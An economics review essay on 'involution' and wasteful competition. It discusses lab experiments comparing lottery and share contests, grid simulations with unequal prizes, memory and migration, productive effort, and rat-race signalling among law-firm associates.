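The students put more effort into the lottery than into the share contest at both levels of luck, although the equilibrium effort was the same. They overbid by 48% in the lotteries and by 31% to 36% in the share contests. Sharing also made their payoffs much more equal, particularly when luck played a smaller role.

This fits a taste for winning, but that taste accounts for only part of the excess effort. With low luck, effort was 16.7 above equilibrium in the lottery and 10.6 above it in the share contest. With high luck, the figures were 15.0 and 11.3. So between 60% and 75% of the excess remained in the share contest, which has no winner.

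Some of the rest may come from a tendency to choose effort levels near the middle of the permitted range of 0 to 100. Cason and colleagues suggest this is one reason effort fell short of 70.7 in the better-performer contest with low luck. It would also help explain why effort was too high in the lottery and share contests, where the equilibrium was well below 50, and about right in the one contest where the equilibrium was 50.

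The students also competed for a prize of zero, and 58% of them put in some effort. The 15 who put in the most effort for that prize also put in about 9 more than the others in all three of the main contests, including the one where they shared the prize. They may enjoy outperforming others even when nobody wins anything, or they may tend to choose high numbers. After controlling for other characteristics, effort for the zero prize predicted effort in the lottery about twice as strongly as effort in the share contest. But it predicted effort in the better-performer contest no better than in the share contest, which is odd if it measures a desire to win.

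### When each extra unit costs more

The prize rule matters much more under some effort costs than others. In *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy put students into groups of four to compete for a prize of 80. They varied the prize rule and the cost of effort separately, which gave four versions of the game. An effort of e cost either e or e²/30, and the equilibrium effort was 15 in every version. Each student played only one version, for 30 periods, with new opponents each period.

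| Rule | Cost per unit of effort | Average effort | Average cost | Average payoff | Total cost as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Constant | 26.2 | 26.2 | −6.2 | 131% |
| Shares | Constant | 23.0 | 23.0 | −3.0 | 115% |
| Lottery | Rising | 29.0 | 39.4 | −19.4 | 197% |
| Shares | Rising | 17.7 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 65% |

With constant costs, sharing the prize made little difference to effort. The students still spent more than the prize was worth, even though there was no winner and no draw, although one student who repeatedly chose 80 raised the average somewhat. With rising costs, sharing reduced effort by about 11 units in both halves of the experiment, to only 18% above equilibrium.

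One reason for the difference is that excess effort lowers a student's payoff more when costs rise. If the other three each put in 15, a student who puts in 30 instead of 15 loses 3 with constant costs and 10.5 with rising costs. The student sees this loss directly in a share contest, but it is hard to notice in a lottery, where the result also depends on whether the student wins the 80.

That doesn't explain why rising costs didn't reduce effort in the lottery and may even have increased it slightly. Chowdhury and his co-authors point out that rising costs make large efforts prohibitive but small ones cheap. In the constant-cost lottery, 8 of the 36 students usually put in almost nothing. With rising costs, most students competed, typically with an effort between 20 and 30. The extra participation at least offset the reduction in effort by the most aggressive players.

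The students also made fewer mistakes when they shared the prize. Their sensitivity to the money at stake, estimated with the quantal response model, was three times as high under sharing as in the lottery when costs were constant, and 25 times as high when costs rose. The experiment can't show whether this is because sharing removes the excitement of winning, removes risk or makes learning easier.

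### Seeing what rivals spend

If learning is the problem, what people find out after each round should matter. Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) tested this in *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* with 123 students at the University of Nottingham, who stayed in the same groups of three for 60 rounds. Each group competed for a prize of 1,000 in either a share contest or a lottery. After each round, some students saw only their own earnings, while others also saw what each rival had spent and earned. In equilibrium, each group would spend 667 in total.

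| Rule | Feedback | Group spending, periods 1–30 | Group spending, periods 31–60 | Later spending relative to equilibrium | Later contests in which spending exceeded the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Own results only | 842 | 657 | 98% | 6% |
| Shares | Rivals' results too | 884 | 794 | 119% | 23% |
| Lottery | Own results only | 1,152 | 1,110 | 166% | 59% |
| Lottery | Rivals' results too | 916 | 752 | 113% | 26% |

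In the second half of the experiment, information about rivals raised spending by 21% in share contests and lowered it by 32% in lotteries.

If players copied the highest earner, spending in share contests would rise, as it did, until the total reached 1,000, the evolutionarily stable level. Average spending settled a little over a third of the way from the Nash level to that level.

Imitation should also raise spending in lotteries, possibly by more. People who spend more win more often, so winners spend more than the group on average, and copying them tends to raise spending. This can push the total past the value of the prize, because the winner still appears to have done well. In simulations by Fallucchi and colleagues, players who copied the winner ended up spending more than the prize was worth. The real students' spending fell when they had the information needed to copy one another.

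Students did copy to some extent, but they relied more on working out a good reply. In the later lotteries with full feedback, a student whose best reply was 100 points below their previous choice tended to cut spending by about 63 points, other things being equal. If the winner had spent 100 points less than the student, the cut was only about 13 points. In share contests, the cuts were 50 and 10 points. Copying was therefore about equally weak under both rules. The difference is that in lotteries, information about rivals also let students work out a best reply, which mattered more than copying.

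In a share contest, people can work out their rivals' total effort from their own results. Suppose the prize is 1,000 and is divided in proportion to spending. A student who spends 200 and receives 250 has won a quarter of the prize, so the group must have spent 800 and the rivals 600. In a lottery, a student who sees only their own results learns only whether they won.

With full feedback, later spending didn't differ significantly between the lottery and the share contest. This is hard to explain if people overspend in lotteries mainly because they enjoy winning, since lottery players could still win. But each version had only 10 or 11 groups, and the effect of feedback took time to appear. Fallucchi and colleagues note that feedback had no significant effect in a 20-period lottery experiment by Mago and her co-authors, or in the first 20 periods of their own.

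In a follow-up lottery, students could choose whether to let their rivals see what they spent. They kept 88% of their later spending private, and groups spent 79% more than the equilibrium amount. So people may withhold information that would help them all spend less.

### Liking to win or failing to learn

Masiliūnas (2023), in *Learning in Rent-Seeking Contests with Payoff Risk and Foregone Payoff Information*, found a way to separate the pleasure of winning from the difficulty of learning. Players divided their money between a contest and an alternative use, and either could be safe or risky. Besides the usual lottery and share contests, the experiment included a version in which players received a guaranteed share of the contest prize, but the money they kept out of the contest bought a chance of winning a separate prize. In another version, both uses were risky.

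People who like winning should put too little into the contest when the risk is reversed, because they can win something only by keeping money out of it. They should be close to equilibrium when both uses of the money are risky. If the problem is instead that luck makes learning hard, behaviour should approach equilibrium slowly in all three versions with risk.

The results mostly support the learning explanation. When players could also see what they would have earned from other choices, they came significantly closer to equilibrium in the share contest than in any of the three risky versions. Average choices matched the equilibrium only when players had this information and faced no risk. The pleasure of winning and misjudged odds helped Masiliūnas explain the differences between the risky versions, so both probably play some part.

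Without the extra information, Masiliūnas's players put too much effort even into the share contest. They could always see their rivals' choices, and the Nottingham students who saw their rivals' choices also stayed above equilibrium in a share contest. The Nottingham students who reached equilibrium had seen only their own results.

Some comparisons find more spending in lotteries, but Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues (2013), in *Resource allocation contests*, found less spending when one player won the whole prize than when players shared it. Masiliūnas notes that they restricted the range of choices, which may have kept spending in the share contest below equilibrium. Loss aversion could also have reduced spending in the single-prize contest. Shupp and colleagues found that attitudes to losses helped predict spending there but not in the share contest, where losses were unlikely. The difference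 in spending between a lottery and a share contest therefore reflects both motives that raise spending and motives that lower it.

### Sharing the prize attracts more competitors

In the experiments described so far, everyone had to take part, though they could choose zero effort. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) let 69 students choose whether to compete. The students added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes, either for $0.40 per correct answer or in a contest for $20 against the recorded scores of three earlier participants. In some periods the highest score won the whole $20, and in others the four divided it in proportion to their scores.

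Before deciding, the students saw how well their three opponents had done when paid by the answer.

| Opponents | Entered when the highest score won | Entered when they shared the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with one exceptional performer | 7% | 51% |

Overall, the students entered 129 of 207 contests with shared prizes and 85 of 207 with a single prize. Entrants solved 1,509 problems under sharing and 1,077 under the single prize, a difference of 40%. The difference came entirely from the number of entrants, since the prize rule did not significantly change how many problems a given student solved. Most of the extra entrants would otherwise have solved the same problems for $0.40 each. Including the work of students who didn't enter, the totals were nearly identical, at 2,580 problems under sharing and 2,517 under the single prize.

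Sharing the prize suits a sponsor who wants more people to work on a particular problem, but attracting more people is a disadvantage if their effort is wasteful. Suppose two people enter a lottery and overbid by 50%, while sharing the same prize would attract four people who overbid by only 30%. Under Tullock's basic rule, the two would use up 75% of the prize and the four would use up 97.5%.

Students also entered too often. Cason and colleagues estimate that in 36% of entries the student could have expected to earn more by taking the fixed rate, while only 8.5% of decisions to stay out were mistaken. Students made the right choice in 86% of single-prize contests but only 69% of shared-prize ones.

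### Involution models divide the prize

Players in the standard involution models receive shares, so overbidding in lotteries is a poor guide to how far real people would depart from those models. In the share contests above, average effort ranged from about equilibrium to 53% above it. Rising costs, which are probably realistic for studying and overtime, reduced the excess from 53% to 18% in the four-player experiment, but students who faced rising costs in the two-player experiment still overbid by 31% to 36%. The Nottingham students reached equilibrium only when they couldn't see their rivals' results. A shop that buys advertising at a fixed price and watches its competitors has neither rising costs nor hidden results to restrain its effort.

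The models also assume that players copy others who are doing better. The Nottingham students copied others much less than they adjusted towards their own best reply. The difference matters little in a large population, where imitation and best reply lead to much the same effort, but in a small group a model based only on imitation would probably predict too much effort.

Imitation would have a different effect if modellers replaced shares with a lottery. Take the five-player game with efforts of 1 or 2 and a prize of 5, and suppose one player chooses high effort. If the players share the prize in proportion to effort, that player loses 0.33 and the others lose 0.17 each, so nobody would copy high effort. In a lottery, the high-effort player wins a third of the time. If everyone then copies the winner, high effort spreads on average from a fifth of the players to a third, even though it has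 the lower expected payoff.

Many competitions that people call involution are closer to the better-performer contest, because an exam with a fixed number of places rewards whoever scores higher. In equilibrium, each student in the experiment by Cason and colleagues would spend 50 in that contest and 12 in the share contest when luck plays a small role. A model that divides university places in proportion to effort could therefore greatly underestimate the waste, even if every student behaved as the theory predicts.

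## Whether richer prizes, neighbours, memory and movement make it worse

In most of the models so far, players compete in a new random group each time. But a noodle shop competes with the same few shops on its street for years, and its owner probably copies them too. Modellers represent this by giving each player a fixed place on a grid. They have also used grids to study prizes that differ from place to place, players who remember past results and players who can move.

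### How a grid simulation works

The grid, or lattice, is like a chessboard with one player on each square. Its opposite edges join up, so every player has four direct neighbours. Each player forms a group of five with those neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's group, so everyone plays five games at once, using the same effort in all of them. Wang and Szolnoki average the five payoffs.

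The computer then picks a player and one of that player's neighbours at random. The bigger the neighbour's lead, the more likely the player is to copy the neighbour's effort. Wang and Szolnoki use the imitation formula given earlier, with noise κ = 0.1.

In this example, effort is either 1 or 2, β is 1, and the prize in every group is 7. All players put in 1 except one, who has just switched to 2.

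1. Total effort is 6 in each of the switcher's five games. The switcher wins a third of each prize, or 2.33, and keeps 0.33.
2. A neighbour plays in two of those games and wins 1.17 in each. The neighbour's other three games contain only low-effort players and yield 1.40 each. On average the neighbour wins 1.31 and keeps 0.31.
3. The switcher is ahead by about 0.027. If the computer picks the neighbour to compare with the switcher, the neighbour copies high effort with a probability of 57%. If it picks the switcher to compare with the neighbour, the switcher goes back to low effort with a probability of 43%.

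High effort can spread here even though it lowers the switcher's payoff, which would have been 0.40 at low effort. This is the spite effect from small populations, but weaker because the neighbour plays three games elsewhere. High effort doesn't spread far at this prize, because if the neighbour copies the switcher, the two high-effort players keep 0.20 each, while the low-effort players next to them keep 0.23 or 0.27. At a prize of 12, the neighbour copies the first switcher more than 99.9% of the time.

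One full step has as many of these updates as there are players. Wang and Szolnoki use 160,000 players, half of whom start at high effort, and run 10,000 full steps. They report the average share of players at high effort over the last 2,000 steps.

### What fixed neighbours change

High-effort players do best when surrounded by low-effort ones. If their neighbours copy them, they compete with one another and lose most of the advantage. Low-effort players, however, benefit from being copied. Wang and Szolnoki call this protection for low effort "network reciprocity", a term from research on cooperation.

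With efforts of 1 or 2, a high-effort player is ahead of a low-effort neighbour only when the prize is above the following levels, which depend heavily on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| One high-effort player surrounded by low effort | 6.8 |
| One low-effort player surrounded by high effort | 10.2 |
| A straight border between two large blocks | 12.9 |

In a well-mixed population, high effort starts to spread at a prize of 7.5 and takes over completely at 11.25. On the grid, it starts to spread at a prize slightly below 7.5, but a solid block of low-effort players can survive at a prize above 11.25. At a prize of 12, low-effort players along a straight border keep 0.95 and the high-effort players facing them keep 0.88, so low effort tends to spread across the border.

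*Modeling the social dilemma of involution on a square lattice*, the 2022 paper that first put the game on a grid, used the exponential sharing rule. According to Li and colleagues, it found that high effort becomes more common when the prize is larger and less common when the prize is divided more randomly. Raising the cost of high effort could make it either more or less common.

Huang and Wang reproduce this model as the special case of their own in which players have no memory. When the efforts are 1 and 15, the social temperature is 1 and the prize is 54, they describe the two efforts as "evenly distributed", which suggests that about half the players use each. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, about 77% would use high effort. Fixed neighbours therefore seem to make high effort considerably less common here.

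### When some places have richer prizes

Real groups compete for prizes of different sizes. Wang and Szolnoki give each group its own prize, drawn at random from a range around an average M₀ and then kept fixed. They use averages of 0, 20 and 50, and individual prizes can differ from the average by up to 30.

Much of the effect comes from averaging over groups with different prizes. Suppose separate groups choose between efforts of 1 and 2. If every prize is 15, everyone chooses high effort. If prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 30, a quarter of them are below 7.5, where high effort isn't worthwhile, and the share at high effort falls to about 69%. If every prize is 5, nobody chooses high effort, but spreading prizes between 0 and 10 puts some of them above 7.5, so some competitors choose it. Unequal prizes therefore reduce the share at high effort where it was large and increase it where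 it was small, even if the groups don't interact.

To separate this from the effect of neighbours, Wang and Szolnoki first run the simulation once at each prize level, with all prizes equal. For an average prize of 0 and a range of 10 either way, for example, they average the 21 results for prizes from −10 to 10. They then compare this expected result with the result when groups with different prizes share one grid.

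When β is 1.2, so that high effort is slightly more effective per unit, the neighbours' influence depends on the average prize. High effort is less common than expected over much of the range of costs and prize differences when the average is 50, and more common than expected, though still uncommon, when the average is 0. The results are broadly similar for β = 0.8 but roughly reversed for β = 0.4, when high effort is very ineffective.

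Wang and Szolnoki call the lower resource level "modest", but the average prize at that level is zero. Half the groups have a negative prize, so their members divide a loss, and players who put in more effort take a larger share of it. Wang and Szolnoki say they offer no realistic interpretation of negative prizes when every group has one, but their unequal case still includes negative prizes. The finding that unequal prizes can make things worse in poor conditions is therefore less relevant to real competitions than it sounds.

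The size of these effects is also easy to overestimate. The maps colour any difference from the expected level of more than 0.0001, which is 16 players out of 160,000. This threshold is reasonable for finding the direction of an effect in a very large simulation, but the coloured areas don't show where the effect is big enough to matter.

### Why a rich location can spread either strategy

Players on the grid copy whoever earns more, but a player may earn more only because nearby prizes are larger. Neighbours then copy that player's effort, whether it is high or low.

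Copying then favours low effort. In a single group with a prize of 50, a lone high-effort player keeps 14.7, but only 8.0 once the other four have copied. A lone low-effort player keeps 4.6, which rises to 9.0 once the other four have copied. A successful low-effort player in a rich location therefore does better as the neighbours follow, while a high-effort player there does worse. Wang and Szolnoki draw on this general argument from cooperation research, in which successful players coordinate the people around them.

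Copying a rich neighbour can also spread high effort even when it earns a smaller share than low effort, as it does when β is 0.8 and high effort costs less than 1.25. Under these conditions, high effort does not persist if all prizes are the same size, at any size from 20 to 80. But when Wang and Szolnoki mix prizes from that range on one grid, some players keep using high effort, a result the paper calls "creating something from nothing".

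For example, suppose one player puts in 1.1, surrounded by players who put in 1, and the prizes in that player's five games average 60. The player keeps about 9.7. A neighbour who puts in 1, and whose five games have an average prize of 45, keeps about 8.1. The neighbour sees the other player doing better and copies the higher effort, although this would lower the neighbour's payoff.

Wang and Szolnoki's calculation for an infinite well-mixed population supports this explanation. There, players copy only others who compete for the same prize, so they can't mistake the advantage of a rich location for that of a better strategy. The results look much like the simple averages and lack the extra effects found on the grid.

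### When the rich places keep changing

Wang and Szolnoki then let the prizes change over time. At the start of each full step, each group has a fixed probability of drawing a new prize from the same range. As that probability rises, the share of competitors making a high effort soon returns to what it would be if every group had the average prize.

This happens because nobody stays in a rich location long enough to lead the neighbours, and because payoffs rise in proportion to the prize. A player who wins a third of 10 one day and a third of 30 the next earns the same on average as one who wins a third of 20 on both days. If each player's location changes constantly, differences between locations stop affecting the average return to each effort level.

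If one district always has the most orders, delivery riders in other districts may copy habits that work only in the busy one. If the busiest district changes from hour to hour, this model predicts that the differences between districts will have little effect on how hard riders work.

### Whether a longer memory helps

Exam scores can remain valid for years, and employees can build up a reputation by working late. To capture such lasting effects, Huang and Wang let players compare their average payoffs over the current round and up to 100 earlier ones. The grid has 10,000 players, who all update at the same time for 1,000 rounds. Huang and Wang also add up the payoffs from the five games instead of averaging them.

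With efforts of 1 and 15 and a social temperature of 1, the effect of a longer memory depends on the prize. At a prize of 30, high effort becomes less common as memory lengthens and eventually disappears. At 48, it becomes more common at first and then less common. At 54 (the paper's text once gives this value as 50), it becomes more common throughout.

The border calculation may explain part of this. It gives the prize above which high-effort players along a straight border do better than the low-effort players facing them.

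| Social temperature | Weight of effort 15 relative to effort 1 | Border favours high effort above | Reported effect of a longer memory on high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 million | 40 | Falls at 30, rises then falls at 48, rises at 54 |
| 5 | 16 | 51 | Falls at 40, rises then falls at 58, rises at 60 |
| 10 | 4 | 90 | Falls, for example at 80 |

High effort falls at the prizes below these border values and rises at the largest prizes above them. Without memory, a lone player who switches to high effort can earn a lot in one round, and others can copy that player at once. With a long memory, that round counts for little beside many earlier ones, so the outcome may depend more on how established blocks of players do against each other. This doesn't explain why the longest memories reduce high effort again at 48 and 58.

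The practical lesson is fragile. At a temperature of 5, raising the prize from 58 to 60, or about 3%, changes a rise and fall into a steady rise. At a prize of 76 and a temperature of 1 or 5, memory makes little difference when high effort costs less than about 25, but clearly reduces its use when it costs more. An education ministry would have to know the sharing rule, the prize and the cost of effort quite precisely to tell whether memory would raise or lower effort.

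Huang and Wang suggest that policymakers might consider how long credentials stay valid. Their model doesn't really test this, because players put in new effort every round and only that effort counts towards their share. Memory changes whom they copy. With a language test, by contrast, a student can prepare once and use the score for several applications. Longer validity might reduce repeated preparation or make each test worth more effort, but the model includes neither possibility.

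### Whether moving away helps

Someone in an overcrowded market might do better elsewhere. Li and colleagues study this on a 100 by 100 grid, with only 2,000 players in the standard version. Each site offers a prize, which is M₁ in one half of the grid and M₂ in the other. Players compete at their own site and the four next to it, against anyone else who can reach those sites. Low effort is 0.1 and high effort is 0.2.

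Each player in this model compares payoffs with another chosen at random from the whole grid. The player may copy the other's effort and may then move to an empty site next to them. A migration rate sets how likely the move is. The results are averages of 50 runs of 3,000 steps each.

| M₁ + M₂ | High effort without migration | High effort with migration |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Below about 20% when one half is 2 to 5 times as rich as the other, nearly universal when it is more than 15 times as rich |
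| 3 | None | Nearly universal, or about 80–90% when the halves are similar |
| 5 | Nearly universal | Nearly universal |

Li and colleagues write that migration "strongly suppresses competitive behavior", and later that it generally suppresses involution across the population. The results at a total of 3 show the opposite. No players choose high effort when they stay put, and almost all do when they can move. The paper also contradicts itself within one paragraph, which goes on to describe low involution without migration and high involution with it. The reported data deserve more weight than the summary, and they don't support the idea that helping people move would reduce wasteful effort.

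The migration rate makes little difference to these results, as long as players can move at all. A higher rate reduces high effort only when imitation is very noisy, and then only modestly.

The increase may occur because migration gives players more rivals. On a grid that is a fifth full, a player who does not move has no rival at about 41% of the sites where they compete. A lone player wins the whole prize at either effort level, so with a prize of 1.5 they net 1.40 with low effort and 1.30 with high effort. Against one low-effort rival, they net 0.65 with low effort and 0.80 with high effort. Players who move settle next to somebody successful, so fewer players remain alone.

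Migration also crowds players into the richer half. At a total of 3 and the highest migration rate, about 90% of players live there if its prizes are 1.5 times as large, and 96% if they are twice as large. Players there then face more rivals and a larger prize, either of which would encourage high effort.

The results on population density fit this explanation. With equal halves and a total of 3, high effort rises from about 75% with 2,000 players to 99% with 3,000, and reaches 100% in larger populations. Crowding also spreads players more evenly between unequal halves, partly because the richer half runs out of room. Each half has 5,000 sites, so with 8,000 players, at least 3,000 must live in the poorer half.

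### Problems with the migration result

The complete absence of high effort at a total of 3 when nobody moves is harder to explain. The simplified theory that Li and colleagues use to check their simulations predicts that everyone will put in high effort once the average prize exceeds 0.63. Without migration, the average is 1 at a total of 2 and 1.5 at a total of 3, so everyone should put in high effort in both cases. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the agreement between theory and simulation as "excellent".

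Part of the gap comes from a shortcut in the theory, which assumes every player meets the average number of rivals, 0.8, at every site. In fact many sites have no rival, and extra effort there wins nothing. Allowing for these sites raises the threshold to about 1.09. That would explain why nobody uses high effort at a total of 2, but at a total of 3 high effort should still earn more on average.

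Players may copy isolated low-effort players, who earn the most, but this effect seems too weak to remove high effort entirely. With the paper's standard noise setting of 1, a player who earns 0.5 more is copied only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for one who earns the same. If players who stay put would choose high effort at a total of 3, migration would make much less difference than the results suggest.

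The results for a total of 2 also conflict. In one passage, fewer than about 20% of players choose high effort when one half is 2 to 5 times as rich as the other. In another, with the same costs and noise and the highest migration rate, more than half choose it once the ratio passes about 2. Until somebody reruns the model, its results are a reason to doubt that mobility reduces involution, but weak evidence for how much mobility increases it.

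### Unequal places and the freedom to move

Li and colleagues find that inequality between regions encourages high effort, while Wang and Szolnoki find that it can discourage high effort when prizes are large. The most important difference between the models is probably that only Li and colleagues let players move. If everyone can move to the richer half, the average prize across the grid matters less than the prize in that half. Making the halves more unequal then has much the same effect as making the prize larger.

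The size of the rich areas also matters. Li and colleagues divided the same total into alternating strips of richer and poorer sites. When the poorer sites offered 0.8 times as much as the richer ones, high effort fell from nearly 100% with two large regions to about 87% with twenty strips. Players spread out more evenly when the rich sites were less concentrated.

Li and colleagues suggest that mixing richer and poorer areas through urban planning could reduce excessive competition. That is a large extrapolation from the model, particularly because the model has no moving costs. A delivery rider can cross town for better orders, but a family that wants a better school may need to buy a flat. Li and colleagues expect moving costs to reduce the crowding.

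### How much depends on copying

The most consistent result is that larger prizes encourage high effort. This holds in well-mixed populations and on grids, under both sharing rules, and with memory or migration. But all the models share the payoff structure that produces this result, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The protection that fixed neighbours give to low effort depends much more on how players learn. On the straight border at a prize of 12, low-effort players keep 0.95 and their high-effort neighbours keep 0.88, so a player who copies the higher earner stays at low effort. But a player who works out the best reply would switch, because high effort would raise their own payoff from 0.95 to 1.34. At that prize, high effort is the best reply wherever the other players are, so the whole grid would switch.

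*Neighborhood size effects on the evolution of cooperation under myopic dynamics* finds a similar sensitivity in two-player dilemmas on a grid. When players choose whatever raises their own payoff instead of imitating others, cooperators and defectors form ordered patterns rather than the protective clusters that cooperators form under imitation. Some of these patterns also help cooperators survive. The paper doesn't study the involution game, but its results are a good reason to try other learning rules before drawing policy lessons from models based on imitation.

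The kind of network may also matter. In *A Multi-Agent Simulation Study of the “Involution” Mechanism in Competition*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated students who compete for graduate-school places and decide whether to share knowledge with people they know. Involution became more severe as the network became less random. The students' network determines who can learn from whom, while the grid also determines who competes with whom. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with the idea that stable neighbourhoods protect low effort. Neither model represents a national exam, in which a student may imitate five friends but compete with a million strangers.

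These grid results come from simulations, not experiments with people. The nearest evidence is from the Nottingham contests, where students relied more on their own best reply than on copying the most successful player. If people on a grid did the same, low-effort clusters would be less stable than in the simulations, and a neighbour's rich location would be less likely to mislead them.

Experimenters could test this by placing participants in overlapping groups with different prizes. Some would see only what their neighbours earned, while others would also see the size of their neighbours' prizes. If people copy their neighbours' effort because they mistake a good location for a good strategy, showing them the prizes should reduce the copying.

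## Whether the prize is fixed and the effort wasted

Nearly all the models so far assume that effort produces nothing and that the prize is fixed, which isn't quite true of the competitions people call involution. A student who crams learns some mathematics, an employee who stays late usually gets something done, and a price war between car makers gives drivers cheaper cars.

Most of the models also assume that it doesn't matter who wins. If the players are identical, a lottery would allocate the prize as well as any contest, without the effort. But suppose a university place produces 100 if the better of two applicants gets it and 60 if the other does. A lottery produces 80 on average. An exam that always picks the better applicant produces 100, so it is worth holding as long as the applicants' combined effort in preparing is worth less than 20. Anyone who calls that preparation a pure waste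 is assuming that the university learns nothing useful from the result, or could have learned as much with less effort.

These are serious objections to treating all competitive effort as waste, but productive effort can still leave competitors no better off.

### When effort adds to the prize

Suppose each unit of effort costs 1 and adds *a* to the prize, where *a* is less than 1. If total effort is X, the players now divide V + aX. Under Tullock's basic rule, a player who puts in e keeps

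(e/X)(V + aX) − e = eV/X − (1 − a)e.

The right-hand side is the payoff in an ordinary contest for V in which a unit of effort costs 1 − a instead of 1. This is because proportional sharing gives each player back exactly what their own effort added, which works like a discount. In the Nash equilibrium of the ordinary contest, players spend V(n − 1)/n in total. They spend the same amount here after the discount, so total effort rises to

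X = V(n − 1) / (n(1 − a)).

Each unit of effort produces *a*, so its net loss is 1 − *a*. Multiplying this by total effort gives a net loss of V(n − 1)/n, which doesn't depend on *a*. For five players and an original prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Added to the prize per unit of effort | Total effort | Final prize | Payoff each | Net loss to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 4 | 80 |
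| 0.5 | 160 | 180 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 320 | 340 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 800 | 820 | 4 | 80 |

In the last row, the players have more than eight times as much to share as in the first, but they are no better off. They would have kept 20 each if nobody had made any effort. Someone who looked only at output would think this group was very successful.

The loss stays the same only because each unit of effort costs the same and players get back what they add. If they divided the original 100 in proportion to effort but split the additional output equally, each would get back only a fifth of what they added. At *a* = 0.5, the group's loss would then be about 44 instead of 80.

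Rising costs also reduce the loss, because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If an effort of e costs e²/16, five players lose 40 between them when effort produces nothing. When each unit of effort adds 1 to the prize, the best level for the group is 8 each. The players put in 16 each and end up with 20 less between them than they could have had. So productive effort can help the competitors, particularly if they face rising costs, as students and employees probably do, but it doesn't always help them.

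### When outsiders benefit

Now suppose that each unit of effort also gives *b* to people outside the competition. The competitors have no reason to take this into account, so they put in the same effort and suffer the same loss. For everyone together, the net loss is

(1 − a − b)X.

With five players and *a* = 0.5, total effort is 160 and the competitors lose 80. If *b* is 0.25, outsiders gain 40, which halves the overall loss. If *b* is 0.5, the gains and losses cancel out, and if it is 0.75, outsiders gain 120, more than the competitors lose. In general, the competition benefits society as a whole when *a* and *b* add up to more than 1.

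Each competitor would be 16 better off if they all agreed to stop, however much outsiders gain from the competition. But if *b* is 0.75, outsiders would lose 120 from this agreement, which economists would call a cartel, while the competitors would save only 80. So even if exhausted competitors are right that they are trapped, it may be a mistake to stop the competition. Competition can also harm outsiders, such as the children of employees who compete by staying late, in which case *b* is negative.

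### When effort reveals ability

Akerlof (1976), in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race*, gave economists their standard model of people who work too hard to look productive. In the model, employers can't observe how productive each worker is, so they use long hours as a sign of it.

Suppose three quarters of a firm's recruits are able, and employers pay 20 more to anyone they believe to be able. An extra hour costs an able recruit 1 and a less able one 2, perhaps because the less able find the work more tiring. If the able recruits work 10 extra hours, the others have no reason to copy them, because the hours would cost them 20 and raise their pay by 20. The able recruits have a net gain of 10, and the others gain nothing.

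If nobody worked extra hours and employers paid everyone the average, each recruit would be 15 ahead. Even the able recruits are worse off in the rat race than they would be if employers knew nothing about anyone. But an able recruit who is the only one to stop working extra hours will look less able, losing the whole 20 in pay to save 10 in effort.

This isn't an involution game, because the number of well-paid jobs isn't fixed. If every recruit were able, they could all get the higher pay. People can therefore waste effort distinguishing themselves even when there is enough of the prize for everybody.

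In the example, employers use what they learn only to decide whom to pay more. If they also used it to give able recruits different work, and each of those recruits produced over 10 more as a result, the information would be worth more than the hours it took to get it. Whether the hours are wasted depends on how employers use the information and whether a test that took less effort would have revealed it too.

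Workers can be pushed to work too much even when the work is useful. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) includes a case in which employers judge workers by their genuine output. Among workers who make an effort, all but the least able work more than they would if employers already knew their ability. The least able work the same amount either way, because employers can't mistake them for anyone less able.

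### Long hours in law firms

Large American law firms are the best-known test case for this idea. Their junior lawyers, called associates, compete for a few years to become partners, who own the firm. Those who fail usually have to leave, under a system known as up-or-out.

*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) traces the long hours to the way partners share income. In a firm where 50 partners split profits equally, a partner who brings in an extra $100,000 keeps only $2,000 of it. This gives each partner a reason to work less, so the firm wants to promote people who like working hard anyway. It can't see this trait directly, so it looks at how many hours an associate has billed. Associates respond by working more hours than they or the firm would otherwise want.

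In the underlying model, set out in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017), lawyers know how hard they find long hours, but firms don't. Firms offer different combinations of hours and pay, and lawyers with the same tolerance for work choose the same firms. Associates at every firm work more than the efficient amount, while partners work less than the efficient amount. Every associate eventually becomes a partner, so the model explains the long hours but not why real firms dismiss so many people.

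To test the idea, Landers and her co-authors surveyed lawyers at two large firms in big cities in the northeastern United States. *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (Rosenthal and Strange, 2006) reports that the lawyers worked long hours, especially the young ones, and wanted to work less even if it meant a lower income. Associates and partners both saw hours as crucial in deciding who became a partner. The Boston Fed's *Rat Race* (1997) reports, however, that partners put the quality of an associate's work first.

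In other surveys, most associates said they would accept less money for shorter hours. In ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% of 2,377 online respondents said they would, and 31.9% favoured cutting their billable hours by a fifth. The magazine calls the survey unscientific, and overworked associates may have been more likely to answer it. WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reports a survey of more than 500 young associates in which over half said they would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours.

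These answers are good evidence that many associates work more than they would like, but weaker evidence of a rat race. A firm might offer only heavy workloads because hiring and training two people costs more than overworking one. A better test would ask associates whether they would cut their hours if no one else did, and then whether they would if every other associate did too. In a rat race, many more should say yes to the second question. Neither answer would show that the extra hours were useless, because clients may be getting legal work they need.

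Rosenthal and Strange used the 1990 US census to look for a rat race in working hours. Male lawyers in their thirties averaged 50.32 hours a week in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, compared with 48.26 in Hartford, Milwaukee and Sacramento. Hours differed little between the two groups of cities for male lawyers in their forties.

Big cities may attract hard workers or make their work more productive, so Rosenthal and Strange also counted each professional's likely rivals. In one version, these were nearby people of similar age and pay. Where getting ahead brought no financial reward, professionals with more rivals worked shorter hours. As the reward grew, having more rivals was associated with longer hours, much more strongly for young professionals than for middle-aged ones. In the three largest cities, rivals added at least one standard working week a year to a young professional's hours.

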